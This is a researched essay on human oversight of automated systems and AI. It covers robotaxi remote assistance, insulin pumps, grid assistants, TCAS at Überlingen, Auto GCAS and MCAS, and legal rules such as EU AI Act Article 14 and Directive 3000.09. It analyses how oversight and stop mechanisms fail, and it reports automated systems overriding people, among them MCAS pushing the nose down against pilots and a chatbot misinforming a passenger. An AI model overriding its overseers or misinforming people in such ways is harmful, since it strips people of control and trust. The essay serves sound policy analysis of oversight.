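Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their self-driving cars get help from people. All seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Markey has asked the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

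The staffing figures don't show how often agents answer Waymo's cars. The cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 20 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give 12,600 answers an hour, or one every 1.9 miles. The true rate is surely lower, but it could be one answer every ten miles or one every thousand.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the important question is whether the car and the remote assistant together are acceptably safe. Waymo has published a partial answer. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, the company counted 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. Those cars could call on remote assistants, and the figure doesn't show how the cars would have done without them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the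 assistants add.

### When every car asks at once

One agent can serve 43 cars only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested an agent's confirmation that it was safe to go. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and that late answers added to the congestion.

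A simple model shows how quickly a backlog can build up. If $c$ agents each need $s$ seconds per question, they can answer $c/s$ questions a second. When $\lambda$ questions arrive each second and $\lambda$ is the larger number,

$$\text{growth of the backlog per second} = \lambda - \frac{c}{s}.$$

Suppose 20 agents each take 20 seconds to answer a question, so together they answer one a second. If the cars send 1.5 questions a second for ten minutes, 300 questions will be waiting at the end, and the last car will wait five minutes for an answer that takes 20 seconds to give. This can happen even when the agents work at their usual speed and every answer is correct.

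Some stopped robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if the company's remote assistants handle each car separately. An assistant who sees only one car's camera feeds may not know that the car behind it has to move first.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power failures so that they would need fewer confirmations. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are and takes cars out of service if necessary. This keeps $\lambda$ within what the agents can handle, but Zoox provides fewer rides as a result. The problem will grow with the fleet unless each car needs fewer confirmations. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would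 need about 470 agents on duty.

Waymo reports that requests per mile have fallen over time. Motional, another of the seven companies, says that routes reviewed by its staff can become training data for the car. Each useful answer may therefore make a similar request unnecessary later.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account.

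The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved off. Nobody was hurt.

The agent lacked accurate knowledge of the situation and gave a wrong answer about something plainly visible at the scene. There was enough time, since the car was stationary and could have waited until the bus left, and the system delivered the answer and acted on it. The agent probably had nothing to add beyond a second reading of the same picture, since the agent's view came from the car's own cameras.

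The case also weakens all seven companies' assurance to Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Software can check a proposed path against the positions of cyclists and walls. It is harder to see how it could reject an operator's answer when it requested help because its own reading of the scene was uncertain.

Markey's office wondered whether the agent had seen an old picture because of a slow connection. A delay of a few tenths of a second wouldn't explain the mistake if the stop arms had been out for some time, though a frozen video might. The NTSB hasn't published what the agent saw, how long the agent looked, or whether the flashing lights were clear on the screen. Waymo scores its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage quick answers, but there is no evidence that it did here.

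Nor does anyone know what the car would have done without the agent's answer, so the agent may have caused the mistake or only failed to prevent it. In December 2025 Waymo had recalled its cars to fix software that could make them pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it knows of happened after Waymo said the update was complete. *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Audacy, 2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating a Waymo that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

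A better procedure could have made the mistake less likely to matter. Suppose wrongly passing a loading school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. The car should then go only if the probability that the signals are active is below about 0.1%. If that probability starts at 50% and an agent gives the wrong answer once in 100 times, a "No" lowers it to 1%, which is still ten times too high. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to about 0.01%, provided the two agents' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the picture itself were misleading. Waiting for the bus to leave is slower but doesn't depend on anyone reading the picture correctly.

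### Telling an insulin pump about lunch

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much glucose damages the body over years, and too little can cause unconsciousness within hours. An automated insulin delivery system measures glucose every few minutes with a sensor under the skin, calculates a dose, and delivers it through a small pump. Most commercial systems adjust the background dose automatically but need the user to announce meals, usually by entering how much carbohydrate they contain.

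Automated insulin systems need users to announce meals because insulin from a pump acts slowly. Its effect peaks roughly an hour or more after delivery, while a meal can start raising glucose within 15 minutes. Suppose someone starts lunch at noon without announcing it. The sensor shows a clear rise at 12:20 and the pump delivers more insulin, which peaks at about 13:30, after much of the glucose has already reached the blood. If the same person announces lunch at 11:45, the insulin peaks at about 12:55, much closer to when it is needed.

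A more aggressive controller can't simply make up for the lost time, because the pump can't take insulin back. In the delay equation used earlier for steering, a controller with a one-hour delay needs about 4.6 hours to remove 90% of a sudden error without overshooting. Real systems do better because they track insulin that has yet to act and predict its effect. But if a system responds too strongly to lunch, the excess insulin can cause dangerously low glucose in the afternoon.

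Control engineers call the announcement feedforward, meaning action on a known disturbance before its effect shows up in the measurements. The user is good at supplying it because they know when they are about to eat, which a glucose sensor cannot detect.

Users are less good at estimating how much carbohydrate a meal contains. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that they often misjudge the amount or forget to enter it. Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate, and a user enters 90 grams for a meal that contains 60. The pump delivers nine units instead of six. If the background dose is one unit an hour, the controller would have to withhold it for three hours to offset the extra three units, and glucose could fall too low before then.

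The table shows results from three small trials. Time in range is the share of the day with glucose between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre, the usual target.

| Trial | Participants | With a full announcement | With less information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinzimer and colleagues, 2008 | 17 adolescents in hospital | Average peak after daytime meals: 10.8 | Peak with no announcement: 12.5 |
| Petrovski and colleagues, 2023 | 34 adolescents, 12 weeks at home | 80.3% in range | 73.5% with a choice of preset meal sizes |
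| Pancreas4ALL | 16 adolescents at a camp, 3 days per method | 79.9–83.3% in range across all methods | The same range covers a rough announcement and none |

In the 2008 trial, participants received only part of the usual insulin dose about 15 minutes before announced meals, and the controller handled the rest of the dosing. Even this partial dose reduced the glucose peak. The comparison by Petrovski and colleagues suggests that precise carbohydrate counts also helped. Participants who counted carbohydrate spent 6.8 percentage points more time in range, or about an hour and 40 minutes more each day, than those who chose a preset meal size, although the preset group also did fairly well.

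Pancreas4ALL, described in *Fully closed-loop systems*, suggests otherwise. Each participant tried all three methods, and time in range differed by at most 3.4 percentage points, or 49 minutes a day. Glucose was dangerously low 1.05% of the time when people entered amounts and 0% of the time with either of the other methods. The trial was too small to establish these differences, and the system may have found meals and activity at a supervised camp easier to handle than those of ordinary life. Still, the result shows that not every algorithm needs an announcement.

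*The CRUMB study* compared announced and unannounced breakfasts in 20 young people using two commercial systems. The change in glucose four hours after eating did not differ significantly between the two. This is weak evidence either way, because the breakfasts contained only 30 grams of carbohydrate and the study reports a larger change two hours after announced meals than after unannounced ones, the opposite of the expected effect of insulin's delay.

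The right comparison also depends on the user. Charlotte Boughton and colleagues (2023) tested a system that needs no meal announcements on 26 adults whose glucose was often too high. Their glucose was in range about 50% of the time with it, against 36% when they managed an ordinary pump themselves. A system that relied on careful announcements might have done better in theory, but not for people who often forget to announce meals.

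### Setting goals and limits

Announcing a meal helps because the user has a few minutes to do it and the controller handles everything afterwards. An operator who sets goals or limits may have hours. Such input works when the person's outer loop is much slower than the controller's inner loop, a condition called separation of time scales.

Suppose a grid operator sets a target for the power flowing through a line, and an automatic controller brings the flow to that target. The operator needs $T$ seconds to see the result and decide on a new target, and the controller needs about $\tau$ seconds to carry it out. Treating both as delay, the operator can correct errors without causing swings if

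$$K \le \frac{1}{\mathrm{e}\,(T+\tau)}.$$

With $T = 300$ seconds and $\tau = 10$ seconds, the limit is 0.071 per minute. The controller adds only 3% to the delay, so the operator can treat it as instantaneous. If the controller also took 300 seconds, the limit would drop to 0.037 per minute, and an operator who kept correcting at the old rate would start to overshoot. A common rule of thumb is to make the inner loop at least five times as fast as the outer one.

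European grids have several such layers for keeping supply equal to demand:

| Layer | Time to act fully | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve that contains a sudden frequency change | 30 seconds | Controllers at power plants and batteries |
| Automatic reserve that restores the frequency | 5 minutes | A central computer |
| Manual reserve | 12.5 minutes | Control-room staff, who request it |
| Plan for the next day | Hours | Planners, using forecasts |

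The nuclear half-hour rule similarly assigns the first 30 minutes to automatic systems. On a power grid, people start to contribute after a few minutes, and contribute most to planning.

AI assistants for grid operators fit into the slower layers. Antoine Marot and colleagues at RTE, the French transmission grid operator, proposed one that would help staff plan ahead instead of giving them more alarms to watch. RTE also organised competitions in which programs ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps. In a 2021 competition, the programs had to warn a human operator before problems occurred. Each warning used up part of a limited "attention budget", so a program that sent warnings constantly would have no budget left for later problems. In 2024 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory described eGridGPT, a language-model assistant intended to test its suggestions in a grid simulation before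 an operator relies on them.

Suppose it is 16:00 and the forecast shows a power line at 110% of its limit by 18:00. The assistant proposes three ways to reroute the power. The grid must survive the loss of any one component, so testing the three plans against the loss of each of 200 important components requires 600 simulations. At a twentieth of a second each, they take 30 seconds. All three plans pass. The operator rejects the first because it would switch equipment at a substation where a crew is working, and the second because it would leave a hospital on a single line while its backup generator is out for repair. The operator has nearly two hours to make these decisions and doesn't have to check the simulations by hand.

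The operator can also turn these reasons into limits for the rest of the evening. Software can enforce a limit such as "change nothing at this substation before 20:00" on every later plan, even if it makes decisions faster than anyone can read them. People also seem to take planning seriously, since users of Claude Code rejected the agent's plans far more often than its individual actions.

There is still little evidence that such assistants improve real grid operation. The competitions mainly measured how well programs kept a simulated grid running, which doesn't show whether operators make better decisions with an assistant. The timing argument is strong and establishes that operators have time to contribute, but it doesn't show that they will set good limits.

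A bad limit can also do more damage than a bad override of a single action, because the limit can affect every decision until someone notices. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Waymo's school bus recall was an outer-loop correction of this kind, and the incidents continued after it. Someone has to check whether a new limit worked, ideally someone other than the person who set it.

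### When is it safe to stop?

Stopping a machine requires little of an operator, who has to notice that something is wrong but needn't know what is causing it or what to do instead. Needless stops also often do little harm, so an operator can reasonably stop a machine on weak suspicion. Stopping works only if the system has a safe state to stop in and can reach it in time.

| Machine | What happens after a stop | What makes the stop safe |
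|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in a cage | The arm holds still | Brakes that work without power |
| Driverless taxi | The car may block a lane or an ambulance | A suitable place to pull over |
| Insulin pump | Glucose starts to rise within hours | An alarm and another source of insulin |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel still gives off about 6% of its full heat at first | Cooling that continues after shutdown |
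| Airliner in flight | There is no safe way to stop | An airport within reach |

The safe state for a car depends on the street. A Waymo that loses contact with remote assistance should keep driving until it finds a place to pull over, according to the company's letter. But a parked car can also be in the way. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how an officer had to move a Waymo manually while police were responding to a shooting in Austin. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving, with help from Waymo. According to the company, the episode lasted under three minutes, which is quick for roadside help but slow in an emergency.

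A routine for reaching a safe state can also cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. An automatic rule to clear the road is sensible after most collisions, but staying in place would have been much safer after this one.

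Halting a software agent between two commands may leave a database half converted, so that neither the old program nor the new one can read it. Engineers can prevent this by grouping changes so that all of them take effect or none do. The stop button is then useful because the database can return to its earlier state.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Unlike a car, an aircraft on a collision course can't slow down to give people time to work out what to do. In July 2002, a person and a machine gave the crew of one such aircraft opposite instructions.

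A Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, near Überlingen. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). Each unit measures the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates how soon the aircraft will meet. If a collision threatens, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

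The BFU, the German accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are descending because of TCAS |
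| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people on board |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision warning on the radar display, and the main telephone system was out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through. The controller in charge noticed the conflict late, had a radar picture that refreshed only every 12 seconds, and did not know what TCAS had told either crew.

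The instruction to descend would probably have separated the two aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. They would also have separated if both crews had followed TCAS. The collision happened because the crews followed different sources, and neither could know in time which one the other had chosen. Better judgement by one person might not have been enough, because a safe manoeuvre for either aircraft depended on what the other did.

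Existing rules didn't make clear whether a crew should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual treated air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as a backup. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, but the international rules had not changed by the time of the Überlingen crash.

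Since a rule change in 2003, pilots must follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Controllers still keep aircraft apart in the minutes before TCAS steps in, when they can see more of the traffic and have time to arrange it. TCAS takes priority in roughly the last half-minute before a possible collision because it has fresher data and can coordinate both aircraft.

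The pilot normally still has to fly the manoeuvre. TCAS allows about five seconds for the first response, which is feasible because the pilot doesn't have to diagnose anything or choose between sources. A later version of the software can also reverse its instructions more reliably if one crew does the wrong thing. This matters because people may not obey a rule about who gives way.

### Leaving the pilot alone until the last second

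In 2014, the US Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

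Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a cautious collision-avoidance system would keep interrupting them. The system's developers therefore required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. Flight tests suggested that pilots who are in control pull up with more than about 1.5 seconds to spare, so the system intervenes only when less time than that is left.

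Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres a second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. Pulling out of the dive takes about another 210 metres. At a height $h$ above flat ground, the pilot has

$$t = \frac{h - 210}{125}\text{ seconds}$$

left before it is too late to pull up. At 800 metres that is 4.7 seconds, and the system does nothing. It falls to 1.5 seconds at about 400 metres. A pilot who hasn't acted by then is probably disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

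The break-even rule for overrides explains why this works, although here the machine overrides the human. Auto GCAS waits until a competent pilot would already have acted, so it very rarely overrides a correct decision. It can also calculate the remaining time more precisely than a pilot can, and it doesn't need several seconds to take over.

The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a steep supersonic dive. An instructor in another aircraft understood the situation and radioed the student to recover, but had no way to move the student's controls. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. A conscious pilot can also interrupt the system with a switch.

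Auto GCAS depends on an accurate map and an accurate aircraft position. Automatic intervention can kill people if the machine acts on bad data, as two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people showed in 2018 and 2019. A flight-control program called MCAS relied on a single sensor. In both crashes, that sensor falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots of the first aircraft countered the program more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time it detects a problem, and never push the nose down so hard that the pilots can't counter it by pulling back on the controls.

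## Do rules that require a human in the loop ask for something people can do?

The designers of Auto GCAS decided exactly when the machine should take over from the pilot. Few laws that require a human in the loop are as exact, and most require the person to be able to do certain things without specifying how much time they will have to do them.

### What the main rules demand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to:

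- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and it gives no times.

Nobody has to comply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes critical infrastructure, and the second includes medical devices and machinery. The rules were delayed partly because European standards bodies twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

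Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). It allows both, subject to conditions.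 Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons count as semi-autonomous by policy alone, so a change of policy could make the same hardware autonomous.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version missed a chance to clarify the phrase about human judgement. A presidential memorandum ordered another revision on 5 June 2026, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by his office. Tan still called the update pending in late July, but it may since have been completed and some of the 2023 wording may have changed.

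Congress may also put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase and also requires weapons to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to record how they selected targets. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't detail what the judgement would look like.

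States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The term caught on, but they report that it has no agreed definition or place in the law of war, and that the United States finds it too subjective. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block stricter wording. The 2025 draft from the treaty's expert group used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

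| Rule | Time it assumes | Knowledge it assumes | Authority it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Enough to notice a fault and act on it, with no figure | The system's limits, the meaning of its output, and the overseer's own bias | Disregard, override, reverse or stop |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Enough for "appropriate" judgement, which may come before activation | How the weapon performs in realistic conditions, and the law of war | Authorise, direct or end its use |
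| Meaningful human control | "Adequate", in one definition that Liu and Xu cite | How the system reaches its decisions | The final say over lethal choices |

Some of these demands are reasonable. An engineer can learn a system's limits over months, and a company can easily give someone permission to override it. Staying aware of automation bias is less useful, because people can know about the bias and still show it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts and teams too.

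A bigger problem is that Article 14 doesn't specify times. It applies the same list to a hiring tool, whose reviewer may have days, and to a grid controller, whose operator may have a minute. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "loop" is a poor word for systems like the hiring tool, because the outcome of a hiring decision doesn't normally return to the source of the information.

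### How an overseer can make a bad system acceptable

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. The policies rest on what Green called "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Experiments suggest that people mostly can't, so the policies give little protection. Green argued that they also do harm, because an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify a flawed algorithm and to avoid responsibility when it fails.

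Suppose caseworkers decide 8% of benefit claims wrongly and an algorithm would get 10% wrong. The agency would not use the algorithm without a reviewer. But if officials believe a reviewer will catch half of its errors, they expect an error rate of 5% and buy it. If the reviewer actually catches one error in ten and changes no correct decisions, the rate is 9%. The reviewer has improved on the algorithm, but out of 100,000 claimants, 1,000 more get a wrong decision than before.

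*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites experimental work by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that having a human in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may reduce its accuracy.

Green's claim about human ability doesn't hold everywhere. For example, doctors improved on an AI system's reading of spinal fractures, and people helped a robot arm succeed where it usually failed. But the argument only needs oversight to be unreliable enough that agencies shouldn't assume it works. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and get public approval of both.

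### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how an operator with little control over a system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues take the timing from the official investigation. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but didn't warn the operator until 0.2 seconds before. The operator had been looking down and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

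An earlier warning could have given the operator enough time to respond. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour and was about 107 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. It could have stopped in about 26 metres with hard braking, so an operator warned at that moment would have had just over four seconds to respond. But an alarm for every object the car can't classify would also mean more false alarms.

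Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they didn't charge Uber. Chiodo and colleagues regard this as scapegoating. The case fits Elish's idea only partly, because the operator was at fault. Investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had relied on one person to watch an uneventful road while ready to brake at any moment. People do this badly after a while, so Uber should have expected the safeguard to fail.

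Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could divide liability, as British courts did when several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos and nobody could tell whose fibres caused the disease. Each employer paid according to its share of the exposure. Shares would be harder to work out for a car company and its operator, because there is no obvious equivalent of years of exposure.

### Counting the questions a machine asks

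Vague wording lets a company satisfy a rule with an operator who can't do much. Chiodo and colleagues try to make the wording more exact with an idea from the theory of computation. They treat the machine as a program that can consult an "oracle", an outside source of answers, and the person as that oracle. A question to the person counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs. They use a route planner to illustrate three arrangements.

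| Arrangement | Real questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can halt the program | The driver accepts or ignores the one route on offer |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer becomes the output | The driver chooses among several routes |
| Involved interaction | Several, possibly with no fixed limit | The planner asks about the purpose and timing of the trip, and may end up suggesting a train |

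A fixed series of questions is mathematically equivalent to one choice at the end among all the possible combinations of answers, but the two are not equivalent for a person. Twenty yes-or-no questions are easy to answer, while the single menu would have more than a million options ($2^{20}$).

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to push companies towards at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction, because a person whom the machine consults often can supply values and catch mistakes early. They accept that frequent consultation makes it harder to work out afterwards who caused an error.

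Chiodo and colleagues' advice suits planning and office decisions, but not fast control loops. An oracle in their model answers instantly, whereas a person might need ten seconds per question, so three questions would take half a minute. The model also classes stopping as trivial because it produces no output, even though a timely stop would have saved Herzberg. They acknowledge in a footnote that stopping may be crucial for safety.

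### What happens if the person does nothing

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) instead classifies human input by whether the process can continue without it. The paper calls input from a person in the loop constitutive, because the process can't continue until the person gives it, and input from a person on the loop corrective, because it changes or stops a process that would otherwise continue.

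Baum and Laux apply this to two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to require a gate. An employee who approves everything can act as a gate without overseeing anything. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this loophole by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch and a person who is prepared and able to use it. By their definitions, the rule that two people must confirm a biometric match adds a gate.

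The choice between a gate and a switch matters a lot when the person is slow. In April 2019 a fire alarm went off at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. Chiodo and colleagues recount that French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so someone had to confirm the fire first. An employee on his third day on the job phoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The fire brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the first detection.

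No AI was involved, but a person was in the loop. Suppose the system had instead called the fire brigade after ten minutes unless the guard cancelled the call. The guard could still have prevented a false callout, and going to the wrong attic would have delayed the call by ten minutes at most. The same default would be terrible for a weapon that attacks people on the ground, because the weapon would fire whenever an officer was distracted. People who write these rules should therefore choose the default by considering what happens if the person never responds.

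Baum and Laux also distinguish correcting a system during operation from correcting it afterwards and from setting limits beforehand. Nobody can correct a car's emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity. It is unclear whether limits alone would satisfy Article 14. The text refers to oversight during use and to a stop button, which suggests someone watching, but the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for other arrangements.

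### Reasons other than accuracy

Accountability, legitimacy and respect for the people affected are serious reasons to involve a person even when doing so doesn't improve accuracy. But most of these reasons support placing that person outside the fast loop.

Accountability doesn't require an operator. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible, even though no employee had approved the message. Having an employee approve each message might even have weakened accountability by giving the airline someone to blame. Li and colleagues argue that anyone who signs off on a machine's work needs the evidence, time and powers to do so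 properly.

On legitimacy, Li and colleagues argue that people must authorise a machine's goals and any changes to them, even if software does the routine checking. Part of their case is a mathematical proof that a monitor needs information from outside the system's own records. Two runs can leave identical records although only one kept to its goal, so nobody can tell them apart from the records alone, just as nobody can tell from a bibliography alone whether a cited paper exists. But a database could supply the outside information as well as a person could. The reason for needing a person is political. Someone with the proper authority has to decide what the machine is for, and can do so days or months before it runs.

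The best argument for requiring a human decision in each case is respect for the person affected. Many people think it wrong for a machine to decide that someone should die or go to prison, however accurate it is. But if respect means that somebody considers the person as an individual, the decision takes time. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male hasn't done that, and the Patriot crew saw only a symbol for a missile. The argument therefore supports slowing such decisions down or forbidding machines from making them. It hardly applies to automatic braking or voltage control, which don't involve judging anyone.

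People have some right to control risks to their own bodies, which is the one reason of this kind that supports keeping a person inside a fast loop. A fighter pilot can interrupt Auto GCAS, and someone with diabetes can switch off their insulin pump, even if the machine would have done better. That right is much weaker when the danger falls on others, as when someone drives through traffic.

### Exercising control in advance

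In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which depends on anyone's reaction time. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one of those people to understand the system and their own responsibility for what it does.

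Auto GCAS plausibly satisfies both conditions, although the pilot does nothing in the last second and a half. Its developers understood what pilots wanted and tested whether it interfered. MCAS failed the tracking condition because it kept pushing the nose down when the pilots had good reason to climb.

Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on this kind of control. Gallego's letter describes procedures to make weapons work as intended, restrict where forces can use them, and let someone stop their use. For example, a commander considering an automatic defence for a ship can spend an afternoon checking air routes, then allow it to fire for one hour over a stretch of sea that no civilian flight is scheduled to cross. If an airliner is diverted into the area after half an hour, the decision no longer fits the situation. The permission must therefore end when conditions change, and someone or something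 has to detect the change.

A company could also abuse the idea by calling any design decision "human control". Baum and Laux sensibly count limits as correction only if they are meant for a particular setting and people can inspect how the system behaves there and revise the limits.

Control in advance also depends on good testing, which governments may be tempted to cut. Gallego worries that the revision of the directive will shorten tests. The Senate draft would have a Pentagon testing office check that weapons work against realistic opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

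### What a rule could require instead

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of enforcing Article 14. The first is a checklist, which an auditor can use to confirm that the overseer has had training and has a stop button. This is cheap, but Uber's car had a brake pedal and a paid operator, so it could have passed a similar check. The second is to observe overseers at work and measure whether they notice errors and override the right decisions.

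A rule for fast loops could start by requiring a company to state how long an operator has to handle each fault assigned to them, and to measure how long operators take in realistic conditions, counting those who never respond. Nuclear regulators already require something similar. If operators have 10 seconds and one in 20 takes longer, the safeguard fails at least 5% of the time, however good their judgement. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to state that its warning left the operator 0.2 seconds, or admit that it was relying on the operator to notice everything without a warning.

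Where people are supposed to check a machine at intervals, Li and colleagues give a formula for how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least $p$, given that the earlier ones were, and the whole stretch between checks must be right with probability at least $\tau$, the longest stretch is

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

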